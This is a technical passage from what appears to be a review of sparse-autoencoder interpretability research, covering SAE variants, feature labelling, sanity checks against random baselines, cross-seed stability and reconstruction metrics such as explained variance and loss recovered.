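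The L0 penalty adds *λ* to the loss for each active feature, whatever its strength. For a single feature, the best output is therefore the full *z* when *z*² is greater than *λ*, and zero otherwise. The thresholds are hard to learn because moving one slightly has no effect on most activations, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over many activations does change, since a few readings always lie close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this change from the readings within a narrow window around the threshold *θ* and use it as the gradient.

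TopK's weakness is that it assigns the same number of features to every token, however much there is to represent. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit across a batch of tokens. Suppose *k* is 2 and two tokens have the readings 5, 4, 3, 0.5 and 2, 0.2, 0.1, 0. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first token and 2 and 0.2 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest readings overall, 5, 4, 3 and 2. In a trained SAE, some tokens used a single feature and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so that a token's features don't depend on which other tokens are processed with it.

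These designs differ more in how well they reconstruct activations than in how interpretable their features are. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people and language models examine randomly chosen features, those from JumpReLU, TopK and an earlier design with a separate gate were about equally interpretable. Bussmann and colleagues did not test the interpretability of BatchTopK features, but argue that it should be similar to TopK's. JumpReLU and TopK both produce more features that are active on over 10% of tokens, and these tend to be harder to interpret. Such features made up less than 0.06% of a 131,000-entry dictionary, but Goodfire kept the L1 penalty out of concern about them.

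### Dead features

During training, some features stop responding to any input. Once a feature's reading is negative on every input, ReLU outputs zero and passes back no gradient, so the feature can't recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures, counting a feature as dead if it hadn't been active in 10 million tokens.

Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead features to match activations that the dictionary reconstructed badly. In the dictionary they studied most, 168 of the 4,096 features were still dead at the end of training, and another 292 were active on less than one token in a million. Gao and colleagues started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a small extra loss that trains dead features to predict what the live ones did not reconstruct. In their largest dictionary, only 7% of features were dead.

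### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary can split one feature into several more specific ones, as well as adding new concepts. This is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, in a dictionary of 512 features, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Because of feature splitting, the size of a dictionary is a poor guide to how many concepts the model has.

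Splitting can also damage the broad features. For example, a dictionary might have one feature for birds and another for penguins. Using both to represent a text about penguins takes two active features. If the penguin feature's direction already includes the bird direction, one is enough, so training favours a "bird" feature that does not activate on penguins. Researchers call this feature absorption. Someone who checked only the texts where the "bird" feature was active would not notice the missing penguins.

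Matryoshka SAEs, introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), address this by training nested dictionaries together. For a series of sizes *m*₁ < *m*₂ < … < *m*ₙ, the SAE has to rebuild the activation from its first *m*₁ features alone, then from its first *m*₂, and so on up to the whole dictionary. As *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) writes it, each reconstruction is

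x̂⁽ᵐ⁾ = b + *f*₁*d*₁ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

If "bird" is among the first features and "penguin" comes later, the early reconstruction is made without "penguin", so "bird" has to be active on penguins too. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that this design is usually at or near the top in tests of removing a chosen concept, but that it doesn't guarantee the same features in every training run.

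### How features get names

A trained SAE provides a numbered list of directions, called features, and someone has to work out what each one responds to. The usual first step is to run a large amount of text through the model and collect the passages where each feature is most active. A person can often see the pattern at once. When there are thousands of features, researchers have a language model read the passages and write a short label for each feature.

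The standard score for a label comes from a procedure that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced for neurons in 2023. A language model sees only the label and some new text, and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Cunningham and colleagues list the results for the first five features in one of their dictionaries, whose order is arbitrary:

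| Label written by GPT-4 | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number "5" and, more weakly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The scores are modest, and the highest-scoring label covers things with no obvious connection. A high score therefore shows that a label predicts activation, but not that the feature stands for a single concept. On average, the features still scored well above neurons and random directions in the early layers, but the advantage was minimal in the final layer.

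Bricken and colleagues also had a co-author score features and neurons without knowing which were which, covering 412 ranges of activation. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning that he couldn't form a hypothesis. The median for features was 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The gap is large, but it depends on one person's judgement of a very small model.

A simpler test is to give a language model only the label and ask it which of two passages activates the feature. Goodfire uses this test and adds a harder version, with one correct passage and three wrong ones, to check whether a label can distinguish a feature from others with similar labels.

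### What the scores miss

A label written from the examples that activate a feature most strongly can be wrong about the weaker ones. One feature in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 98% when the feature is strongly active and 25% when it is barely active. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled examples from the whole range of activation strengths, as Goodfire does.

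A label can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high score because it covers every case in which the feature is active, and the scoring text contains too few other uses of "stop" to reveal the error. They say the score reflects recall, the share of the feature's activations that the label covers, far more than precision, the share of the label's predictions that are correct. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific. Measuring precision properly would require a language model to predict activations on a great deal of text, which takes a lot of compute.

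Most labels describe only what activates a feature, which may be a poor guide to what the feature does. Goodfire found that many of the most influential features are active on punctuation or special tokens. Claude, which wrote the labels, typically described these features as being about the token, but they were storing information about the preceding text. In a separate test of effects, Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to use a feature's label to judge which tokens the feature makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

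*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) varied the script, wording, language and meaning of inputs to Google's Gemma-3-27B. Changing the script affected the features most, and changing the meaning affected them least. The pattern was nearly the same in a dictionary 16 times as large. A label that names a meaning could therefore be accurate in one script and unreliable in another.

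Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) show in *LangFIR* that a feature can easily seem to represent a concept when it doesn't. They looked for features active on every sample in a particular language, such as Portuguese, then ran random token sequences through the same model. Nearly all of the candidates were active on the random sequences too, so they weren't specific to Portuguese. Typically fewer than five features per language remained. Ablating the top two in each layer made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had little effect on other languages. For English, however, ablating the features did almost nothing.

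Jørgensen and Hansen avoid language-model labels by using tags that people had attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They treat each feature as a detector that assigns a tag, such as "baseball", when the feature is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They then choose the feature and tag that agree best, using a score that combines precision and recall and adjusts for how common the tag is. This directly addresses overly broad labels, but it can only find concepts that somebody has tagged.

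### From a one-layer model to open dictionaries

Within about a year, researchers went from training SAEs on toy-sized language models to training them on commercial ones. The table lists the main steps. Its last column gives the number of active features per token, which depends on *λ* if the SAE uses a penalty. If the SAE uses a limit, the researcher chooses the number directly.

| Source | Model | Features in the dictionary | Active per token |
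|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer transformer with 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 | Depends on the L1 penalty |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Pythia, 70 and 410 million parameters | Twice the activation's dimensions in the labelling test | Depends on the L1 penalty |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million, of which 12 million were alive | Depends on the L1 penalty |
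| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million, of which 7% were dead | Exactly *k* |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | About 131,000 | Depends on the L0 penalty |
| Bussmann and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 3,072 to 24,576 | 16, 32 or 64 on average |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 16,000 and 262,000 | A low and a high setting |

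Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used Templeton and colleagues' dictionary. Gao and colleagues trained their dictionary on 40 billion tokens and found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active features. They also looked at random activations and warn that many of the features they found in GPT-4 still responded to a mixture of things.

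Reconstructing activations well from very few features isn't enough to make a dictionary useful. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary with unlimited entries could contain a direction for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active feature but explain nothing about it.

Researchers outside the large companies mostly use dictionaries that others have trained and published. Wong and colleagues used Llama Scope, from 2024, for Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma Scope 2 for the 1- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. Both collections include a dictionary for every layer of these models, so researchers can compare layers without training anything. Goodfire also offered hosted tools for Llama 3, but withdrew them in February 2026.

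### Matrix factorisation in vision models

Research on image classifiers developed a related way to find concepts without labels. Methods such as CRAFT collect activations for many images, usually of one class, into a matrix *A* with one row per image and one column per unit. They then look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

*A* ≈ *UW*ᵀ

Each column of *W* is a concept direction, and the matching column of *U* gives that concept's strength in each image. Neither matrix may have negative entries, so concepts can only add to one another, which encourages the method to split images into parts. This constraint also requires the activations themselves to be non-negative, which is a problem for language models. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had to retrain some of their text classifiers to have positive activations before applying the method.

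The factorisation uses far fewer concepts than an SAE, often a couple of dozen per class, and needs no trained encoder. To analyse a new image, one holds *W* fixed and solves for the non-negative strengths that best reproduce the activation. Solving for all the strengths together avoids the kind of error that made B disappear in the worked example.

Like an SAE's features, the concepts have no names. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, add that the same concept can highlight the body of a guitar in one image and the fretboard in another. In their method, a language model first proposes 25 named concepts for each class. An image-and-text model then scores how well each concept matches every region of every image. These scores replace *U*, so the method learns only *W*.

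On 500 classes from the ImageNet collection of photographs, they tested whether adding back the most important concepts restored the classifier's prediction and whether removing them destroyed it. Their named concepts scored 0.97 and 0.90 on these tests, compared with 0.92 and 0.81 for CRAFT. FACE, a factorisation method that also takes the classifier's output into account, scored higher than both on the removal test, at 0.94.

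Poché and colleagues judge concepts by whether they help someone predict what a model will do. They use a language model in place of the human user, give it some examples with explanations, and test how well it predicts a text classifier's answers on new examples. Over more than 24,000 experimental settings, non-negative factorisation was the most helpful method overall. Singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation that allows negative entries, did better on several of the usual metrics, but its concepts were less useful for predicting the classifier's answers.

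## Tests of whether learned features belong to the model

An SAE produces a list of features for any activations it is trained on, so the list alone is no evidence that the model has those features. The dictionary might recover variables that the network computes, or it might divide the activations in a way that merely suits the SAE's training objective. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases with proofs about when a decomposition is unique, synthetic data with known features, and controls that randomize part of the dictionary or the network.

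### When activations determine their features

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues could check which features their tiny networks stored because they had made the features themselves. Nobody has a list of a real model's features, so it matters whether the activations alone determine them.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that learned features do belong to the model under certain assumptions. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most *K* of *M* concept directions, with no negative strengths. They also assume that different sparse combinations always give clearly different activations, and that every set of *K* concepts occurs, at freely varying strengths. Then no other dictionary can reproduce all the activations with fewer than *K* active features per input, and a dictionary with fewer than *M*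 entries would need at least 2*K* features on some inputs. The theorem doesn't exclude larger dictionaries that use *K* features or more.

The assumption about combinations does much of the work. Take a dictionary with the directions *T* for "tree" and *S* for "sidewalk", an example that Peng and colleagues use informally. A rival dictionary has *T* and the combined direction *T* + *S*. An input with tree at strength 2 and sidewalk at strength 1 fits both:

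2*T* + *S* = 1 × *T* + 1 × (*T* + *S*)

An input with a sidewalk but no tree distinguishes the two dictionaries, because the rival could reproduce it only by giving "tree" a strength of −1, and negative strengths aren't allowed. But if all inputs contain at least as much tree as sidewalk, both dictionaries reproduce all of them. When the two strengths are equal, the rival needs only one active feature instead of two, so training for sparsity would favor the wrong dictionary.

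Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than the number of concepts, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues prove that such a dictionary, if well trained, still recovers the most common concepts. The guarantee covers any concept whose frequency is more than some constant times the combined frequency of all the concepts too rare to fit in the dictionary. The proof assumes that the researcher sets the number of active features correctly and that any concept sometimes occurs without any given other one. A separate version covers concepts that form a hierarchy.

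These theorems assume, but do not show, that a language model's activations are sparse sums of concepts. Cui and colleagues (2026) have a less encouraging theoretical result. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), it shows that SAEs can't fully recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

### Artificial data with known features

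Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs recover known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 dictionary entries and about 20 active features, so none could fail because of a badly chosen size or sparsity. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some dictionary direction was above 0.8.

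When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. Yet the reconstructions from these three designs still reproduced about 67% of the variation in activations (an explained variance of 0.67). Explained variance alone would not have revealed that nearly every direction was wrong.

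Features in real models differ greatly in frequency, so the researchers also ran a version in which some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. This broadly agrees with the theorem about common concepts, and it means a dictionary could reconstruct activations well but miss a rare, important concept.

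The artificial space is very crowded, though. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's storage formula, *k* log(*m*/*k*), gives about 100 dimensions for 20 of 3,200 features present, ignoring constant factors, so the test is near the limit of what even a nonlinear decoder could recover. If Gemma 2-2B had 73,728 concepts with 160 present at once, the formula would give about 1,000 dimensions, well below the 2,304 in its residual stream. On the other hand, the artificial features occur independently, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would make the task harder. TopK's success also doesn't seem to carry over to real activations, where it was no easier to distinguish from random baselines than the other designs.

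### Dictionaries with random parts

For those baselines, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2-2B but froze or constrained part of each one. One version had a decoder with fixed random directions. Another had an encoder with fixed random directions, so only the thresholds and the decoder could learn. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

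They compared these with ordinary SAEs on several tests. In the probing test, a classifier tries to detect a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from one feature. Guessing scores 0.5. The causal editing test copies the strengths of selected features from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". The model should then output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language its people speak. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features, averaged over three training runs.

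| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen dictionary also scored 0.88 for the accuracy of its features' labels, against 0.90 for the trained one. The researchers conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, so good scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

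Saying that the baselines "match" trained SAEs overstates the full results. The paper's main comparison uses the best baseline for each test, but no single baseline does well on all of them. The random decoder comes close on probing but is far behind on editing. Across models, layers and baselines, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. With three runs each, the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that there is no difference.

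The soft-frozen baseline is also not fully random, because its vectors can still learn. A unit vector can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given concept direction lying within reach of these vectors is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is a good argument against close alignment, but each vector can still turn a long way towards a concept. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which limits the cosine with any perpendicular direction to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. Completely fixed random directions scored about 0.55 on editing, so even a little learning seems to help considerably.

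A high score for a random baseline discredits the test, but it doesn't show that the trained dictionary's features are arbitrary. Korznikov and colleagues say explicitly that their paper is not a verdict against SAEs. A random dictionary is still applied to a trained model's activations, which contain information about topics, places and languages. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will respond mostly to a single topic, place or language.

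Other tests separate trained from random dictionaries more clearly:

- *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on how GPT-2 works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Changing a few features controlled this computation markedly worse with a frozen random decoder than with trained dictionaries.
- *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained SAE with a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity. The task was to match corresponding items, such as terms in different languages. The trained one was significantly ahead in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the random one did worse than the plain activations in the main set of tasks.
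- In *SAE-Audit* (2026), which predicts the outcomes of clinical trials, 46% of the selected SAE features passed a test of whether a concept name predicts when the feature is active. For random directions, the figure was 20%.

Probing looks like the weakest of these tests. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds a dictionary directly from the matrix that turns a model's final vector into logits, without any training or text. On Gemma 3-4B, this dictionary scored 0.84 with a single feature, against 0.89 for a trained SAE, and it matched the SAE when the classifier could use 50 features. Its directions come from the model's own weights, so they aren't random, but a good probing score is still no reason to think that dictionary learning was needed.

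### Networks with random weights

Another control randomises the network instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose developers also published the untrained starting weights. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on the untrained ones, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers with the same average and spread. As a negative control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so that a word had a different vector each time it appeared.

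A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per SAE. It then used the label to predict whether the feature was active on marked tokens in passages. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the negative control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too.

A network with random weights could pass without having learned anything, because it starts from the same vector each time "the" occurs and its layers transform that vector in a fixed way. An SAE can pick out the resulting direction, and the label "the word 'the'" predicts very well when that feature is active. The feature is present in the activations, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network learned to compute.

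Heap and colleagues found evidence of this difference by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In random networks it stayed low, with most features active on one or a few tokens. The dictionaries of trained and random networks therefore differed in a way that the label scores did not reflect. But the gap in label scores between trained and random networks was wider for the smaller Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that label scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models.

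### Dictionaries from different seeds

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. If activations have one correct decomposition and training finds it, SAEs trained from different seeds should learn the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of a small Pythia model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the seed.

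The features come in no particular order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each feature with a unique partner in the other dictionary and maximizes the average cosine. They did this separately for encoder and decoder vectors, and called a feature shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this standard. For two dictionaries of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. A cosine of 0.7 is far above what chance would produce in so many dimensions, but it still allows an angle of about 45 degrees between two shared directions.

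Even with nine seeds instead of two, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no match in any other dictionary. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its nearest partner in the other dictionary responded to short strings inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss interpretable features that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

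The overlap in features varied a good deal with the SAE. It was higher with an L1 penalty than with TopK, higher after longer training, and lower in larger dictionaries. Earlier work on GPT-2, which used an L1 penalty and smaller dictionaries, had found that over 90% of features were shared.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2-2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, so it can settle long before the features do. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the features will agree if training reaches the best solution and that solution is unique. When two dictionaries disagree, either condition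 may have failed, and low overlap alone doesn't show which.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated, for each feature, how often a similar direction appears in another run. The average was about 75%. This is higher than in Paulo and Belrose's tests, but Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never.

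Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones. This was true even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features were active less often. Labels for unstable features mentioned a "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features, whose labels more often described phrases and broader meanings. The features that differ between seeds thus mostly capture minor surface details of the text, at least in this small model.

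Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs span largely the same subspace, so the runs seem to describe the same region of activation space with different axes. Two dictionaries with matching directions could still differ in which inputs activate them, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures separately whether the directions match and whether the same features are active on the same inputs.

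Agreement between runs wouldn't prove that features are real. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, gives the same directions every time on the same data, but few researchers would expect each direction to be a concept. Training on different data is a more demanding test. When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26 to 59% of the features matched between any two SAEs. For PCA, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%. This is good evidence that SAEs find some structure that doesn't depend on the particular training text.

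### Splitting, absorption and dictionary size

Dictionaries of different sizes differ more systematically, because of feature splitting and absorption. Chanin and colleagues, who named absorption in 2024, studied features for the first letter of a word. For example, a "starts with L" feature isn't active on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

Peng and colleagues give a numerical example of both effects. They trained SAEs on the vectors that Google's Gemini Embedding 2 produces for whole texts, and looked for features that detect words by their first letters. The table gives the share of inputs with each two-letter beginning that activated a feature.

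| Dictionary size | What the feature detects | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "ap" | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "as" | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |

The larger dictionary still has a feature that seems to detect words beginning with "a", but it fails to activate on most words beginning with "ab", so ablating it would be a poor way to remove the model's representation of that first letter.

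Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that no dictionary size gives the right set of units. They trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first and found that many of these directions could be broken down further. For example, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If this continues at every size, the phrase "the features of the model" has no fixed meaning, and researchers have to choose a level of detail that suits their purpose.

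Peng and colleagues dispute this. Their theory predicts that common features persist as the dictionary grows, and that broad features lost to splitting eventually return alongside the narrow ones. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. Detection of "a" got worse at first, then improved in the largest dictionaries.

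They suggest that the intermediate stage occurs because small dictionaries have limited space and merge several concepts into one direction. One feature in a 4,096-feature dictionary was active on both mathematical transforms and the robots in the *Transformers* films. They could write its direction as a mixture of features from the largest dictionary, which had separate features for the two. When they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features as the largest one, the temporary loss of "a" disappeared, so splitting may come mostly from too tight a limit on active features.

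This is the best evidence so far that dictionaries converge on something. However, an embedding model gives one vector for a whole text, so the result may not carry over to the activations that a language model computes at each token. A feature's persistence also doesn't mean that it can't be broken down further, since "Einstein" could appear in every dictionary above a certain size and still be made of parts.

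### Features that need more than one dimension

Dictionaries would inevitably disagree to some extent if a concept isn't a single direction. The standard example is the circle that Engels, Michaud and colleagues found for the days of the week. If Monday is at 0 degrees, each later day is about 51 degrees further round. Adding two days then means turning by about 103 degrees, and adding seven leads back to Monday. They also found that the models used this circle to solve some calendar problems.

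An SAE can only combine directions with non-negative strengths, so it needs several features to cover the plane. It could use seven, one pointing to each day, with only one active per day. It could also use just three, spaced 120 degrees apart, which can reach every point in the plane with at most two active. If one of the three points to Monday, Monday activates only that feature. If all three rotate by 60 degrees, Monday becomes the sum of two equally strong features, neither of which points to a day. These two rotations and every one in between reconstruct the circle perfectly, so different seeds could learn different ones without either being wrong.

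Work from 2026 extends this to curved surfaces in general, called manifolds. According to Hoang and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues show that SAEs can capture a manifold in two ways. A group of features can span the whole space that contains it, or separate features can each cover a small patch. Both ways capture the information, but no single feature represents the variable. A label such as "Tuesday" would describe one patch without showing that the days form a cycle. Gerasimov and colleagues cite the same work as a reason to expect the kind of disagreement between seeds that they found.

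Curvature also matters for steering. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the activation is only about 22% as far from the centre of the circle as the activation for any real day, and later layers may never have received one like it. Moving along the arc would avoid this problem, but adding a fixed vector can't do that.

A feature with a single direction can have different effects in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature from Gemma 2-2B's activations in many contexts and recorded how all the logits changed each time. In three kinds of SAE, these changes rarely lay along one line. Features connected with facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions. Features active while the model was copying a word from earlier in the prompt had scattered effects, as one would expect, since the copied word is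 different each time. Such a feature may well belong to the model, but as part of an operation rather than as a concept with a fixed meaning.

### The case that neurons are already interpretable

All of this work assumes that a network's own neurons are too tangled to study directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal Goodfire essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that this assumption was a mistake. He thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to have several unrelated functions, and that most of these cases have "ordinary, mostly fixable" causes.

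Cammarata's strongest evidence is from vision. Researchers first studied polysemantic neurons closely in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in architecture that help deep layers learn. By his count, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were then easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had several neurons that were each more specific. If lack of space caused superposition, neurons in the small networks should have responded to unrelated things.

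He also withdraws an example that he and Olah had published, in which a car feature appeared to spread over a set of dog neurons. They had taken this as a way of storing the car for later layers to read back, but he now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that counts "poles", apparently the positive and negative sides of each neuron. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. He thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from neurons that grow by association. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

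The vision experiment is persuasive because size and data stayed the same while interpretability changed. The language figures are much less certain. Cammarata says that they depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a stricter judge could count those as separate things. Heap and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, since features of random networks can also get convincing labels. Neurons from a randomised Qwen model would be a useful comparison.

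Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists ways this can happen. For example, a network can store its concepts in perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. Conversely, superposition can exist elsewhere in the network even if the neurons are interpretable. A transformer's MLP layers usually have several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of them write to that stream. If nearly every neuron has a different role and writes its own direction, the stream contains more concept directions than dimensions, which is superposition. So even if Cammarata is right about the neurons, researchers would still need a way to decompose the stream.

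## Measurements of what a dictionary leaves out

A dictionary that missed most of the activation would explain little, even if every feature in it matched a real concept. Researchers check for this by comparing the reconstruction *x̂* with the original activation *x*, and by running the model with *x̂* in place of *x* to see how much worse its predictions become.

### Explained variance and loss recovered

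The first comparison gives the explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖*x* − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always returns the mean scores 0.

The second comparison uses the model's loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Let *L* be the loss of the intact model, *L*_rec the loss with the reconstruction in place, and *L*_del the loss with the activation deleted. Then

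loss recovered = (*L*_del − *L*_rec) / (*L*_del − *L*)

If the intact model has a loss of 2.0, deletion gives 12.0 and reconstruction gives 2.3, then loss recovered is 9.7/10, or 97%.

The score is high mainly because deleting the residual stream halfway through a model destroys everything the model had computed, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The score also depends on what replaces the deleted activation. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses zeros, while *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the mean activation. If using the mean gave a loss of 7.0 in the example, the same reconstruction would score only 94%. The reconstruction raises the loss by 0.3 in both cases, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this increase as the main measure for its dictionaries on Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

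Any measure based on this loss depends only on the probability of the correct next token. Suppose the intact model gives 50% to the correct token and 40% to one wrong token, and the reconstruction moves that 40% to a different wrong token. The loss doesn't change, although the model's output does. Gao and colleagues therefore also measured the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all tokens with and without the reconstruction.

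### Loss expressed as training compute

One way to judge whether a rise of 0.3 in loss is large is to estimate how much less training compute would have produced the same loss. Suppose, for illustration, that loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so that doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3%. A model with a loss of 2.3 would then have been trained with about one sixteenth of the compute of a model with a loss of 2.0. On this scale, a dictionary that recovers 97% of the loss still raises it as much as removing most of the training compute would.

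In 2024, Gao and colleagues replaced the activation at one layer of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network, with its reconstruction from a 16-million-feature dictionary. They used passages of 64 tokens. GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. Relative to replacing the activation with zeros, the same dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss. The 10% figure doesn't show which abilities suffered, and a model trained with a tenth of the compute may not fail at the same things as GPT-4 with the dictionary in it.

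That result is now old, but nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for a model from 2025 or 2026. The calculation requires knowing how loss falls as compute increases in a family of similar models, and often only the developers know this.

Later papers mostly report the percentage of loss recovered, which is close to its maximum. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' comparisons, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens recovered 99.5% of the loss and one trained on 500 million recovered 99.7%, although features from small training sets were much less reproducible. These SAEs had 1,700 to 1,900 active features per token, which is very little sparsity.

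### How one direction can hide the rest

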